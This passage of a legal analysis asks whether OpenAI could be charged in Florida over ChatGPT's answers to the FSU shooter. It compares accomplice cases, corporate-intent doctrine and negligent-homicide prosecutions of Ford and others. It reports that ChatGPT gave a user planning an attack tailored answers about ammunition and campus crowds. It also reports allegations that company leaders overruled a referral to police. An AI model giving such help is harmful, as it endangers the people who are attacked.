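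FedEx was offered a settlement, which other companies in its position had accepted. *U.S. prosecutors launch review of failed FedEx drug case* (Levine and Ingram, 2016) reports that Google had paid $500 million over advertisements for online pharmacies and that United Parcel Service had settled over its deliveries for $40 million. Neither faced criminal charges. Companies settle such cases so often that judges have had few chances to say how much a large business must know about its customers' crimes, and how much it must want them to succeed, before it is guilty too.

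FedEx refused to settle. Prosecutors added three counts of money laundering, but in March 2016 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed fourteen counts because the time limit for bringing them had expired, according to Courthouse News' *FedEx Ducks Bulk of Feds' Drug Trafficking Case*. Prosecutors had believed that an agreement with FedEx paused the time limit, but it did not cover all the FedEx companies they charged. Breyer was to try the remaining four counts in June without a jury. Vash's *FedEx Lives to Deliver Another Day* quotes the prosecution's view that the remaining dispute was "whether FedEx knew and intended" that it was delivering drugs for no legitimate medical purpose.

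The trial began on a Monday, and prosecutors dropped the case that Friday. Courthouse News' *FedEx Ducks Illicit Drug-Shipment Case* reports that Breyer called the defendants "factually innocent" and said they "did not have criminal intent". He emphasized FedEx's repeated offers to stop collecting packages from any customer the government identified as a lawbreaker, and said the DEA had been unwilling or unable to supply the names. Notes taken by DEA staff, which he had ordered prosecutors to hand over, supported FedEx's account of its meetings with the agency.

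Prosecutors abandoned the case, so it produced no ruling that another court would have to follow, but it does suggest what evidence can help a company that knew something was wrong. One FedEx executive had written that it was becoming "more apparent to us that many of these companies are fraudulent". That was evidence that FedEx knew about the fraud, but its offers to the DEA were evidence that it did not intend to help it. The policies on users who make threats, which Uthmeier has demanded from OpenAI, could help the defence in the same way if they show employees trying to stop people like Ikner.

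The comparison is less favorable to OpenAI on the question of who could have spotted the criminal. FedEx carried closed boxes, and its lawyers said it could not tell a valid prescription from an invalid one, so it could plausibly wait for the government to identify offenders. No agency could have identified Ikner to OpenAI from his chats before the shooting, because the chats were on OpenAI's systems, not the government's.

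### Backpage's edited advertisements

Backpage was a classified advertising website that the US Justice Department called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads when it seized the site in 2018. Prosecutors charged seven people who had created or managed it, mainly under the Travel Act, a federal statute that covers the use of interstate business to promote certain crimes. The Act requires an intent to promote or facilitate the unlawful activity, so indifference is not enough for a conviction, as is also true for an accomplice.

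Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers to criminal liability for generative AI, sets out how prosecutors tried to prove that intent. They said Backpage's staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements and then published what was left. Staff also coached advertisers to reword their ads to get past the site's rules. The company capped the number of reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. When its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section, Backpage sought that business.

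Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and its sales and marketing director, Dan Hyer, pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In November 2023 a jury convicted Michael Lacey, a co-founder; Scott Spear, the executive vice president; and John Brunst, the chief financial officer. Lacey's conviction was for money laundering, so the verdicts against Spear and Brunst are the better evidence of what jurors thought about promoting prostitution. The main obstacle in California's earlier prosecution over Backpage was federal immunity for online services.

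Lauria's operators passed on whatever message a caller left, whereas Backpage's employees read ads, saw that they advertised crimes and improved them. A jury could easily infer intent from that. None of the disclosed facts about OpenAI involves an employee doing anything comparable.

### What the Supreme Court requires

The federal rule for accomplices comes from *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a case about a marijuana sale that ended in gunfire. An accomplice must take an active step to further the crime and must intend to make it easier to commit. The Supreme Court held that a person who takes an active part in a crime, knowing beforehand everything it involves, has the necessary intent. But it expressly declined to decide whether a gun-shop owner has that intent when he sells a weapon to a criminal, knowing but not caring how it will be used.

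That reserved question is close to the one about OpenAI, and the Court has since moved towards an answer in civil cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a victim of the Islamic State's attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the group, whose supporters had used the platforms to recruit and raise money. The statute, quoted by Mentzer (2025), covers anyone who aids terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", which sounds easier to prove than purpose. The justices still ruled unanimously for the companies, finding no close link between the platforms' help and the attack, and no intent to assist the Islamic State.

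Under *Taamneh*, a court weighs the amount of help against the helper's state of mind, according to the official summary republished by CYRILLA, an online law database. The more direct help a defendant gave, the weaker the proof of a guilty mind can be to establish liability, and vice versa. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test*, this means in practice that a business offering the same off-the-shelf service to everybody is not an accomplice to customers who misuse it.

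OpenAI should be careful about relying on *Taamneh*, though. Mentzer argues that the justices ultimately decided the case on the ground that people are not usually liable for failing to act, while the law on the helper's state of mind remained unclear. Twitter was accused of leaving accounts and posts in place, but ChatGPT wrote answers, which is hard to describe as failing to act. A closer comparison is the platforms' recommendation software, which had shown the Islamic State's videos to likely viewers. The justices were not troubled by the software, because it matched any kind of content with anyone who might want to watch it.

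The fullest recent statement of the law is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers for supplying dealers who sold to traffickers working for drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most such suits, so Mexico had to allege that the manufacturers had knowingly broken the law themselves, and it alleged aiding and abetting. Although the case was civil, the justices had to apply the criminal law of accomplices, and they unanimously ruled against Mexico.

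Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, had little doubt that some dealers were selling illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. She held that an "ordinary merchant" does not become liable for crimes committed with his goods just because he knows some buyers will misuse them. He has to promote the crime and make it his own. She even thought it "far from clear" that a manufacturer could ever be liable for selling to a dealer it knew to be crooked, if it sold to him on the same terms as to honest dealers. This is the closest the Court has come to answering the question about the gun shop, and its reasoning tends to favor the merchant.

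Her example of a guilty merchant was Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court upheld in 1943. An ordinary doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets of morphine a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts, pressed him to buy, and carried on after the federal narcotics bureau had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

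A Florida prosecutor would have one advantage over Mexico, because the Tallahassee case concerns a specific crime with a known date, place, victims and accused man. Mexico could not identify the crooked dealers or point to any particular illegal sale that a manufacturer had assisted, and Kagan held that such a general accusation requires proof of help that was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Uthmeier needs to show that someone meant to help with this particular crime, but not that ChatGPT helps criminals systematically.

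In March 2026 the Court applied similar reasoning to copyright in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* recounts that Cox, an internet provider, had received notice of more than 160,000 instances of alleged piracy on its subscribers' connections. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the justices ruled for Cox. According to Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the necessary intent can be proved only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

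Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's list was too short. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) quotes Sotomayor's complaint that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", meaning liability for other people's wrongs. Even she found no proof of intent in Cox's case. If a court ever applied the majority's test to crimes, Uthmeier would have to show that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting or that OpenAI had tailored the chatbot to such attacks. The whole service must be tailored that way, so an answer fitted to one user would not obviously qualify.

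*Cisco v. Doe*, a later ruling about a technology company, adds almost nothing on how much a supplier must know or want, because the Court was deciding who can sue. Members of the Falun Gong movement alleged that Cisco's surveillance technology had helped the Chinese government persecute them. The Court ruled for Cisco in June 2026, by six votes to three according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026). It held that the two statutes the plaintiffs relied on do not allow private suits for aiding and abetting.

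*Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson*, *Cox* and *Cisco* are all civil cases, whereas Lauria, Roy, FedEx, Direct Sales, Rosemond and the Backpage executives all faced criminal charges. None of the decisions binds a Florida judge interpreting section 777.011, because the Supreme Court was interpreting federal law and *Lauria* comes from an intermediate court in another state. They would still be persuasive. Kagan repeats an old formula that an accomplice takes part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", and Florida's standard jury instruction requires much the same thing. It is also difficult to see why a supplier's general knowledge should support a murder conviction if it will not support an award of damages.

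### ChatGPT compared with FedEx and Backpage

Just Security's guide draws three factors from the contrast between FedEx and Backpage: how specific the help was, whether the business treated criminals differently from other customers, and whether it had shaped its operations around crime. These factors are the guide's own reading of two prosecutions, one of which collapsed within a week, so no court has to use them. They are still a sensible way to organise the evidence, because each is a clue to what the people in charge wanted.

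Equal treatment favours OpenAI, because nothing officials have disclosed suggests that Ikner got a different version of ChatGPT from other users or special attention from anyone at the company. Backpage's coaching was useful only to people advertising something illegal, whereas the kind of answers Ikner received could be just as useful to people with innocent reasons for asking. His question about how many deaths attract national coverage fits this argument least well, although journalists and researchers ask that too.

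The guide overstates how equally FedEx treated its customers, since prosecutors alleged several special arrangements for online pharmacies. They said FedEx required its credit department to approve new pharmacy accounts because the government kept closing such businesses before they had paid their bills. FedEx also allegedly put the pharmacies in a separate sales category to protect its salespeople's commissions, and held their packages for collection. The first two arrangements protected FedEx and its salespeople financially without helping the pharmacies break the law, while the third arguably helped deliver the pills. So separate treatment is not always a sign of guilt, and a prosecutor would have to ask whom it was meant to benefit. If OpenAI had special rules for conversations about violence, they would presumably count in its favour unless they made violence easier.

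OpenAI's business is even easier to defend than FedEx's. Prostitution ads were central to Backpage's strategy. Prescription deliveries brought in only a small part of FedEx's annual revenue of $47.5 billion, according to AJOT's *FedEx Beats U.S. Case Over Illegal Online Drug Shipments*. People planning murders must be a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI gains nothing when one of them succeeds. Even if people at OpenAI put profit ahead of safety, as Uthmeier suggests, that would not give the company the kind of stake in a crime that the inflated rent gave the English landlord.

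The US Justice Department has taken a similar position on software in general. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. He was discussing digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but added that the law is "technology neutral". OpenAI's lawyers will probably quote him. But his remarks don't bind Florida's prosecutors, and he was describing developers without criminal intent, while OpenAI's intent is in dispute. He also had in mind people who write code and release it. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and can monitor the conversations, so it has more chances to learn about a crime than a programmer who has released code for others to run.

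The state's best argument is that ChatGPT's help was specific. FedEx moved boxes that other people had packed, Lauria's operators took down other people's messages, and Twitter displayed other people's posts. ChatGPT wrote its answers for Ikner and, according to Uthmeier, tailored them to his gun and his campus. Among the businesses in these cases, only Backpage and Roy came close to giving help so tailored to what the customer wanted to do, and the part of Roy's help that the judges excused was the general advice.

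Detailed help is evidence of intent because a person normally has to understand a plan to help with its details. The Backpage employee who deleted the price of sex from an advertisement had read it. But ChatGPT fits its answers to everyone's questions, so a detailed answer is weak evidence of what anybody at OpenAI understood. Prosecutors might reply that the company took care not to find out. According to the guide, deliberately avoiding the facts can help to prove a guilty state of mind, but it ordinarily substitutes for knowledge, and a Florida jury would still have to find a conscious intent that the shooting happen.

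Uthmeier's most promising evidence would therefore be about what OpenAI's employees knew. An employee who had read Ikner's messages before the attack, understood what he was planning and let the software keep answering him would be in much the same position as the petrol seller in *Lauria*. Prosecutors would then have to show that this employee's state of mind counts as the company's.

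## How a company can have criminal intent: the New York Central case

A company has no mind of its own, so courts judge its intent by looking at the people who work for it. American courts have done this in criminal cases for more than a century, using a rule borrowed from civil suits called respondeat superior. Under this rule, a company is responsible for what its employees and agents do within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The leading case, New York Central, involved a railroad's secret discount on shipping sugar.

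### The railroad and the sugar refiners

In the spring of 1904, the New York Central railroad's published price for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed by letter to carry sugar for one Detroit dealer, W. H. Edgar & Son, for 18 cents, because they feared Edgar would otherwise use the water route. The sugar companies paid the full price and later claimed back the difference. Congress had banned such rebates, and a jury convicted both the railroad and Fred Pomeroy, its assistant traffic manager. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), Pomeroy was fined $1,000 on each of six counts and the railroad $18,000 on each, or $108,000 in all.

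The railroad argued that fining the company would punish innocent shareholders. It also argued that its directors had never approved the rebates and had no power to approve a crime. If these arguments were right, no company could be guilty of such an offence, which is roughly what the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone had believed.

Justice William Day, writing for the Court, started from civil law, which already made a company pay for harm an employee did on the job, even if the employee had acted recklessly or against express orders. Day thought it "only a step farther" to punish the company criminally, and saw no good reason why companies should not be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents". He also reasoned that punishing only the managers had failed to stop rebates because the railroads kept the profits.

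As courts now apply the rule, a company can be convicted only if one of its agents commits a crime within the scope of the job and means, at least in part, to benefit the company. For example, a shipping manager who bribes an inspector to get his firm's goods through exposes the firm to a conviction, but if he steals the goods and sells them for himself, only he is criminally liable.

Two parts of Day's opinion should worry a Florida prosecutor. First, Congress had specified in the rebate law that an agent's act counts as the railroad's act, and section 777.011, Florida's statute on principals, has no such provision. Second, Day accepted that some crimes "in their nature cannot be committed by corporations", though he did not list them. Murder is an obvious candidate, although the government's lawyers had cited an earlier federal case about deaths caused by a shortage of life preservers as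 an example of a crime that companies could commit.

### Florida's version of the rule

Section 1.01 of the Florida Statutes defines "person" to include corporations wherever the context permits. Judges made the rule on whose guilt counts as the company's, mainly in two cases about more ordinary crimes than murder.

The first case, *State v. Municipal Auto Sales, Inc* (1969), concerned the sale of a used Corvair. Two salesmen at a Miami dealership allegedly agreed on a price of $1,150 with the buyers, had them sign a blank contract, and later filled in $1,547. In the Florida District Court of Appeal, both sides accepted a three-part test: the employees' crime must be related to their work and committed in the course of it, it must further the company's business, and the company must have "authorized or acquiesced in" it. The judges found that the charges met the test because the dealership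 had allegedly taken the money knowingly and so acquiesced in the fraud.

The last part of the test may be easy to meet, even though few boards of directors authorise crimes. In *West Valley Estates, Inc. v. State* (1973), a land company had a permit to dredge, and Wittman, the vice-president who ran its Florida operation, told the contractor to go beyond the permit's limits. Neither the board nor the president knew. The Florida District Court of Appeal still upheld the company's conviction, noting that the dirt had ended up on the company's land. It added that Wittman's title was not essential. A company is liable for the crime of any agent to whom it has given authority in the part of the business where the crime takes place.

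Other states are stricter about which employees' fault can be attributed to a company. In an Arizona case summarized in PastPaperHero's *State v. Far W. Water & Sewer, Inc*, judges checked that these employees were "high managerial agents". On this point, Florida itself is stricter about punitive damages than about criminal convictions. A plaintiff who seeks punitive damages for a company's own gross negligence has to show wilful and malicious conduct by a "managing agent", as the Florida District Court of Appeal (2019) explained.

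A Tallahassee judge must follow the Corvair and dredging cases, even though neither comes from the First District, unless the First District has ruled on the point itself. Under these cases, the guilty employee at OpenAI need not be Sam Altman or anyone close to him. A reviewer with authority to decide what happens to dangerous accounts would probably be senior enough. An accountant who happened to see one of Ikner's messages probably would not count, because handling dangerous accounts is not part of an accountant's job.

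OpenAI has a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools to assist in violence, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). The policy would not necessarily protect the company if an employee broke it, but it would be useful evidence against any claim that the company had acquiesced, if OpenAI enforced it.

### A conviction without a sentence

First-degree murder carries death or life imprisonment, and a judge can impose neither on a company. A fine is the natural substitute, but section 775.083 of the Florida Statutes, the state's general provision on fines, allows them for an offence "other than a capital felony", and first-degree murder is a capital felony. If jurors convicted OpenAI on the theory that Uthmeier described in April, the judge would have no obvious sentence to impose. The judge might order compensation for the victims' families,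 or find authority for a small fine elsewhere in the code.

OpenAI's lawyers could use this gap to argue that the legislature never meant companies to face the charge. The argument is respectable but not conclusive, because the statute on principals defines who is guilty without specifying the punishment. Uthmeier could avoid the problem by charging an individual, or charging the company with a lesser crime.

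The lesser crimes would cost OpenAI little. The ordinary maximum fine for second-degree murder or manslaughter is $10,000, though a judge can raise it to double the offender's gain or double the victim's financial loss. OpenAI's gain would be whatever Ikner paid for ChatGPT, if he paid anything. The victims' losses could be far larger, since two mid-career men died, but even doubled they would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, thinks the damage to OpenAI's reputation could matter more than the sentence, according to AFP's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026).

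### Answers that no employee wrote

Pomeroy helped arrange the rebates, the salesmen allegedly cheated the buyers, and Wittman ordered the dredging. Each committed a criminal act with a guilty state of mind, so the judges only had to decide whether to hold the employer responsible too. Intent was fairly easy to prove in the railroad case. The managers' letters set out the deal, and the trial judge told jurors that they could infer guilty intent from secrecy, such as the railroad's roundabout way of paying the rebates.

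No employee wrote ChatGPT's answers to Ikner, but a company can act through a machine, as a water company does through its pumps, so a court could probably treat supplying the answers as OpenAI's act. It is harder to attribute the required state of mind to the company. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, make the usual point that courts do not attribute intent to software and look instead at the people who developed it. An accomplice must want the crime to happen, and respondeat superior cannot attribute that intent to a company if none of its agents had it.

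Prosecutors have won large criminal cases against companies, but AFP notes that those cases relied on human decisions. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, faced more than $5 billion in criminal fines and penalties in 2026 for its part in the opioid crisis. In that case and in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, executives, salespeople or engineers had made choices and cut corners. Tokson says the Florida case is different because "it was a product that encouraged this crime".

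Volkswagen is the better comparison, because software did the cheating there too. Its cars detected when they were undergoing an emissions test and polluted less until it was over. That did not help the company, because people had designed the software to do this, so using software is not a defence in itself. But Uthmeier has no one at OpenAI who designed ChatGPT to help shooters, or who knew what it was telling this one. He could try to fill that gap in roughly three ways.

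### An employee who knew

The most conventional way to show that OpenAI had criminal intent is to find an employee who had read Ikner's messages before the attack, understood them and had the authority to step in. No public evidence shows that such an employee exists. It is also not publicly known whether OpenAI's systems flagged Ikner's account before the attack, and few details are public about what the company did with conversations about planned violence before April 2025. OpenAI says it identified the account after the shooting, but its software could have flagged the account months earlier without anyone reading the conversation.

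However, the lawsuit by Vandana Joshi, Tiru Chabba's widow, says that ChatGPT should have had guardrails to alert someone when a user appeared to be planning imminent harm, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 12 2026* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report. If OpenAI had no such guardrails, its employees are less likely to have known about Ikner.

The best evidence of how such an alarm works comes from the February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes complaints alleging that an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of the killer, Jesse Van Rootselaar, for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the attack. The complaints say a safety team reviewed the conversations and recommended referring them to the police. In June 2025, they allege,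 the company's leaders vetoed the recommendation and deactivated the account instead, and she then registered for another. Futurism reports that the plaintiffs also claim OpenAI's own instructions explained how to do so.

Altman has apologised to the town for OpenAI not reporting the account, but the company has largely defended the decision. It cited users' privacy and said that its leaders, unlike its safety staff, did not see an imminent threat in the chats. NPR reported that by April 2026 OpenAI's published rule was to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

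If the complaints are accurate, by June 2025 OpenAI had reviewers who read flagged conversations and superiors who decided what to do about them. That would be useful to a prosecutor, because a court could attribute what these people knew to the company. The evidence comes from a flag in a separate Canadian case, two months after the Tallahassee shooting, so it doesn't prove what anyone knew about Ikner. But it gives Uthmeier a reason to ask whether the same review process existed in April 2025 and whether Ikner's chats ever reached it.

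Even in the Canadian case, the plaintiffs have had trouble establishing who made the decision. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted thirty complaints filed on 2 September by people present at the shooting. Those complaints attribute the decision to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Nineteen days later, the province of British Columbia also sued. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), relaying the Guardian, says the province's complaint names Altman among the leaders who overruled the safety team and relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The allegations don't strictly contradict each other, but a criminal jury would want to know whose state of mind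 it was judging.

The public cannot check how clear the warning was, either, because OpenAI has refused to give the province the killer's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Florida's prosecutors are better placed to judge because they already have Ikner's chat history.

Suppose the worst version of the Canadian allegations is true and something similar happened with Ikner. The leaders would have been acting within their jobs, and also for the company's benefit, since the September suits accuse them of protecting "the corporate brand". They would still not obviously be accomplices. An executive who keeps quiet to avoid bad publicity does not want a shooting, because that would make the publicity much worse, and one who shuts down the killer's account makes it a little harder for the killer to get help. The case would be stronger if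 the account stayed open and ChatGPT kept answering, but prosecutors would still need evidence that somebody wanted the attack to succeed, since otherwise their case would be about recklessness.

### Adding up what several employees knew

Perhaps no single employee knew enough, but several knew some of the relevant facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports that federal law requires for large cash withdrawals. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and others knew the rest, the bank knew them all. The appeals court approved this instruction because it worried that companies could otherwise escape liability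 by dividing their work so finely that nobody understood the whole.

Other courts have been wary of pooling what different employees knew. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this approach in a civil fraud case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation and required proof that somebody at the company had the guilty knowledge. No Florida court appears to have used pooled knowledge to convict a company of a killing.

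Pooling employees' knowledge would help Uthmeier only if some employee knew the missing facts. One OpenAI engineer might have known that ChatGPT answered detailed questions about ammunition, and a colleague might have known that users sometimes planned attacks. Together they would know that ChatGPT might one day help an attacker, which OpenAI could hardly deny anyway, but they would not know about Ikner unless a third employee had read his messages. That employee might be a witness or a defendant even without pooling.

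It is also hard to see how a court could combine employees' purposes as it might combine their knowledge. If one clerk knows the amount and another knows the law, together they know both. But a wish that people should die can't be divided among employees in this way, so if nobody at OpenAI had that wish, combining everyone's state of mind would not produce it.

### Treating the answers as OpenAI's own

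The remaining approach is to stop looking for an employee and treat ChatGPT's output as OpenAI's own statements. A Canadian tribunal for small civil claims came close to this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. According to Just Security's guide, the tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

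*Moffatt* gives Uthmeier a good answer only if OpenAI tries to distance itself from its own product. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness but not intent, so it never had to decide whether the chatbot or the airline had any intent. Just Security's guide notes that the decision did not rest on respondeat superior either. It is also a Canadian civil decision, which Florida judges don't have to follow.

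Some scholars would go much further. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argued that courts should sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions of its automated systems. He borrowed the idea from philosophers who think that a forgetful man's notebook can be part of his mind. He worries that companies will otherwise escape liability as they hand decisions from employees to algorithms. Just Security's guide describes a possible, more modest change, in which courts would apply the *New York Central* test to an AI system as if it were an employee, asking whether it acted within the scope of its "employment" and to benefit the company.

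Under Diamantis's proposal, OpenAI would "know" everything Ikner typed, even if no human had read it, because it was all on the company's systems. That would overcome the biggest factual weakness in the case. The modest version would also help, because answering users' questions is the job OpenAI gave ChatGPT.

Neither idea establishes purpose so easily. Even if a court agreed to treat ChatGPT as an employee with intentions, it would have to decide what ChatGPT intended when it told Ikner about the Student Union. The most natural conclusion is that it intended to answer the question. To find that it also wanted the attack to happen, jurors would need evidence from the conversation, such as encouragement, and officials have disclosed nothing of that kind.

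Florida judges are also unlikely to stretch the law here, because state law requires them to read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Diamantis was proposing a change in the law. A court in Tallahassee would have to make that change in a murder case and apply it to answers that OpenAI's systems had already given.

### The documents Uthmeier asked for

Uthmeier's question is "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and his subpoenas fit the last two parts better than the first. The Florida Attorney General's Office published the subpoena list in April.

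| What the subpoenas cover | Dates | What it could help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training materials on users' threats to harm others or themselves | 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026 | What staff were supposed to do about a user like Ikner |
| Policies and training materials on cooperating with the police, including reports of past, present or future crimes | Same period | Whether anyone had a duty under company rules to report him |
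| Organisation charts of executives and senior managers, and a list of ChatGPT employees with their roles | 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and 17 April 2025 | Who had authority over those decisions |
| Public statements and media about the FSU shooting | No range given | What OpenAI has said about its own part |

The organisation charts are the most useful item under Florida's rule, because a company's guilt depends on an agent with authority in the relevant part of the business. The office did not explain why it chose those dates, but investigators could use the three charts to see who was in charge as the rules changed. They could then question or charge those people.

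The period for the policies ends exactly a year after the shooting, so it includes the months when OpenAI was handling the Tumbler Ridge account. Investigators could compare the rules from before and after April 2025 to see what the company changed. They might be able to make only limited use of that comparison at trial, because Florida's evidence rules generally bar using later safety improvements to prove earlier fault.

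Surprisingly, the published list doesn't include records of whether anyone flagged or reviewed Ikner's account, which would be the most direct evidence of "who knew what". It also omits employees' emails and the results of safety tests. Prosecutors may have asked for these since without announcing it. But judging by the published list alone, they seem to have been looking more for people responsible for a bad system than for somebody who knew about Ikner.

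Ramsden and Loring compare this with a recent civil case in New Mexico, in which a jury found Meta liable for harm to children. The evidence was that Meta knew of specific, continuing harms, received repeated internal and external warnings, and continued with design choices that made the harms worse while misrepresenting to the public how safe its platforms were. They think Florida's prosecutors are looking for similar evidence about OpenAI. Tokson told AFP that a compelling case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risks but did not take them seriously enough.

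Such documents may exist. An engineer might have warned in 2024 that ChatGPT would answer a would-be attacker's questions one at a time without detecting that together they pointed to an attack, and a manager might have decided to release the product anyway. That would be a human decision, like the ones in the Purdue and Volkswagen cases, and it would count as OpenAI's under *New York Central* and Florida's version of the rule. Ramsden and Loring suggest that criminal liability can follow if developers knew criminal use was likely or consciously ignored clear risks. That is right for some crimes, but accomplice liability requires intending the crime, and the manager in this example risked other people's lives without wanting anyone to die.

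The phrase "should have done what" is even further from describing an accomplice's state of mind. Under a few laws, failing to prevent a violation is enough for a conviction. Federal food law allows a court to convict the head of a supermarket chain over a contaminated warehouse without proof that he did anything wrong himself. Congress chose that rule for food and drugs, but Florida's murder statutes contain nothing like it. An executive who should have built a better warning system could lose a civil suit. To convict him or OpenAI of a crime for that failure, prosecutors would need an offence based on recklessness or culpable negligence, and proof that the failure was serious enough to meet that standard.

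## Companies prosecuted for deaths: Ford, SabreTech and Uber

The charge that best fits the phrase "should have done what" is manslaughter by culpable negligence. Prosecutors who brought it would not need section 777.011, or proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted Ikner to succeed. They would accuse the company of causing two deaths itself by building and releasing a chatbot that it knew, or should have known, was likely to get people killed. Ford, the aircraft repair company SabreTech and Uber have faced criminal charges or a criminal investigation over deaths linked to their work, but none was convicted of homicide.

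### What Florida means by culpable negligence

Florida's manslaughter statute covers a killing "by the act, procurement, or culpable negligence of another" that is not justified, excusable or murder (Florida Senate, *2025 Florida Statutes*, 2025). When the charge is culpable negligence, prosecutors must prove a killing and a causal link between the death and the defendant's culpable negligence (Florida Third District Court of Appeal, *Hodges v. State*, 1995).

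The standard jury instruction, in Law of Self Defense's *FL Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases 7.7* (2018), defines culpable negligence as consciously doing something that the defendant "must have known, or reasonably should have known," was likely to kill or seriously injure. The defendant must act consciously but need not be aware of the danger. OpenAI released ChatGPT consciously, so jurors could in principle convict the company even if its staff never thought about shooters but should have.

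The rest of the instruction is much harder to satisfy. The Florida Supreme Court's text, available on Justia, requires negligence that is "gross and flagrant" and shows "an utter disregard for the safety of others". Judges have applied those words strictly. The Florida District Court of Appeal (1992) considered the case of J.A., who was carelessly handling a loaded rifle near a friend when it slipped. He grabbed for it, hit the trigger and killed the friend. The judges held that this might be gross negligence but could not be culpable negligence.

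Prosecutors may have even more trouble proving "likely." Releasing ChatGPT was not necessarily likely to cause a death that would not otherwise have happened, even though some of its users will certainly plan violence. Prosecutors would do better to describe the dangerous conduct narrowly, as letting the software keep answering questions about ammunition and crowds from a user who has been discussing school shootings. That is much more likely to end in a death than releasing a chatbot.

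Legal experts told AFP that negligence and recklessness were the most plausible charges, and its report adds that these are often misdemeanours. In Florida, that is true for injuries but not for deaths. Under the statute in Syfert's *Florida Statute 784.05* (2025), exposing someone to injury through culpable negligence is a second-degree misdemeanour, and injuring them is a first-degree misdemeanour. Manslaughter is a second-degree felony, punishable by up to 15 years in prison for an individual. Uthmeier could therefore bring felony charges for the deaths of Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and misdemeanour charges for the people who were wounded.

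Florida ordinarily gives prosecutors two years to bring a first-degree misdemeanour charge, so they would have to file any charges over the wounded by April 2027, before Ikner's trial. The state sets no time limit for charging a felony that results in a death.

### The Ford Pinto

In August 1978 a van rear-ended a 1973 Ford Pinto near Goshen, Indiana. The car burst into flames, and three teenage girls died. Ford had announced a recall two months earlier, but the family did not receive a notice until 1979. A grand jury indicted the company on three counts of reckless homicide. Pulaski History's *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later* (2025) reprints press reports of the trial in Winamac. The prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, argued that Ford knew the fuel tank was unsafe and sold hundreds of thousands of Pintos anyway.

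His main witness was Harley Copp, a former high-ranking Ford engineer. Copp testified that people in a Pinto could survive being hit from behind at 40 to 50 miles per hour, but that Ford had saved money by designing a fuel tank to withstand only 20. A similar witness from OpenAI would presumably help Uthmeier.

Ford's lawyers replied that the Pinto was an ordinary small car. Douglas Toms, a former head of the federal road safety agency, called it "very conventional" and no more likely to catch fire than other subcompacts of its year. The lawyers also disputed Cosentino's account of the crash. A hospital orderly testified that the driver, Judy Ulrich, told him before she died that she had turned back for her petrol cap and that the van hit her while she was stopped. If so, the impact was harder than Cosentino claimed, and a better tank might not have saved her.

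The jurors first voted eight to four for acquittal, and after 26 hours of deliberation they acquitted Ford unanimously. Some said afterwards that they did not think the Pinto was safe, but that the evidence was too weak to convict. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*, Judge Harold Staffeldt had refused to admit several documents that Cosentino considered crucial, after saying in court that he had probably admitted too much already.

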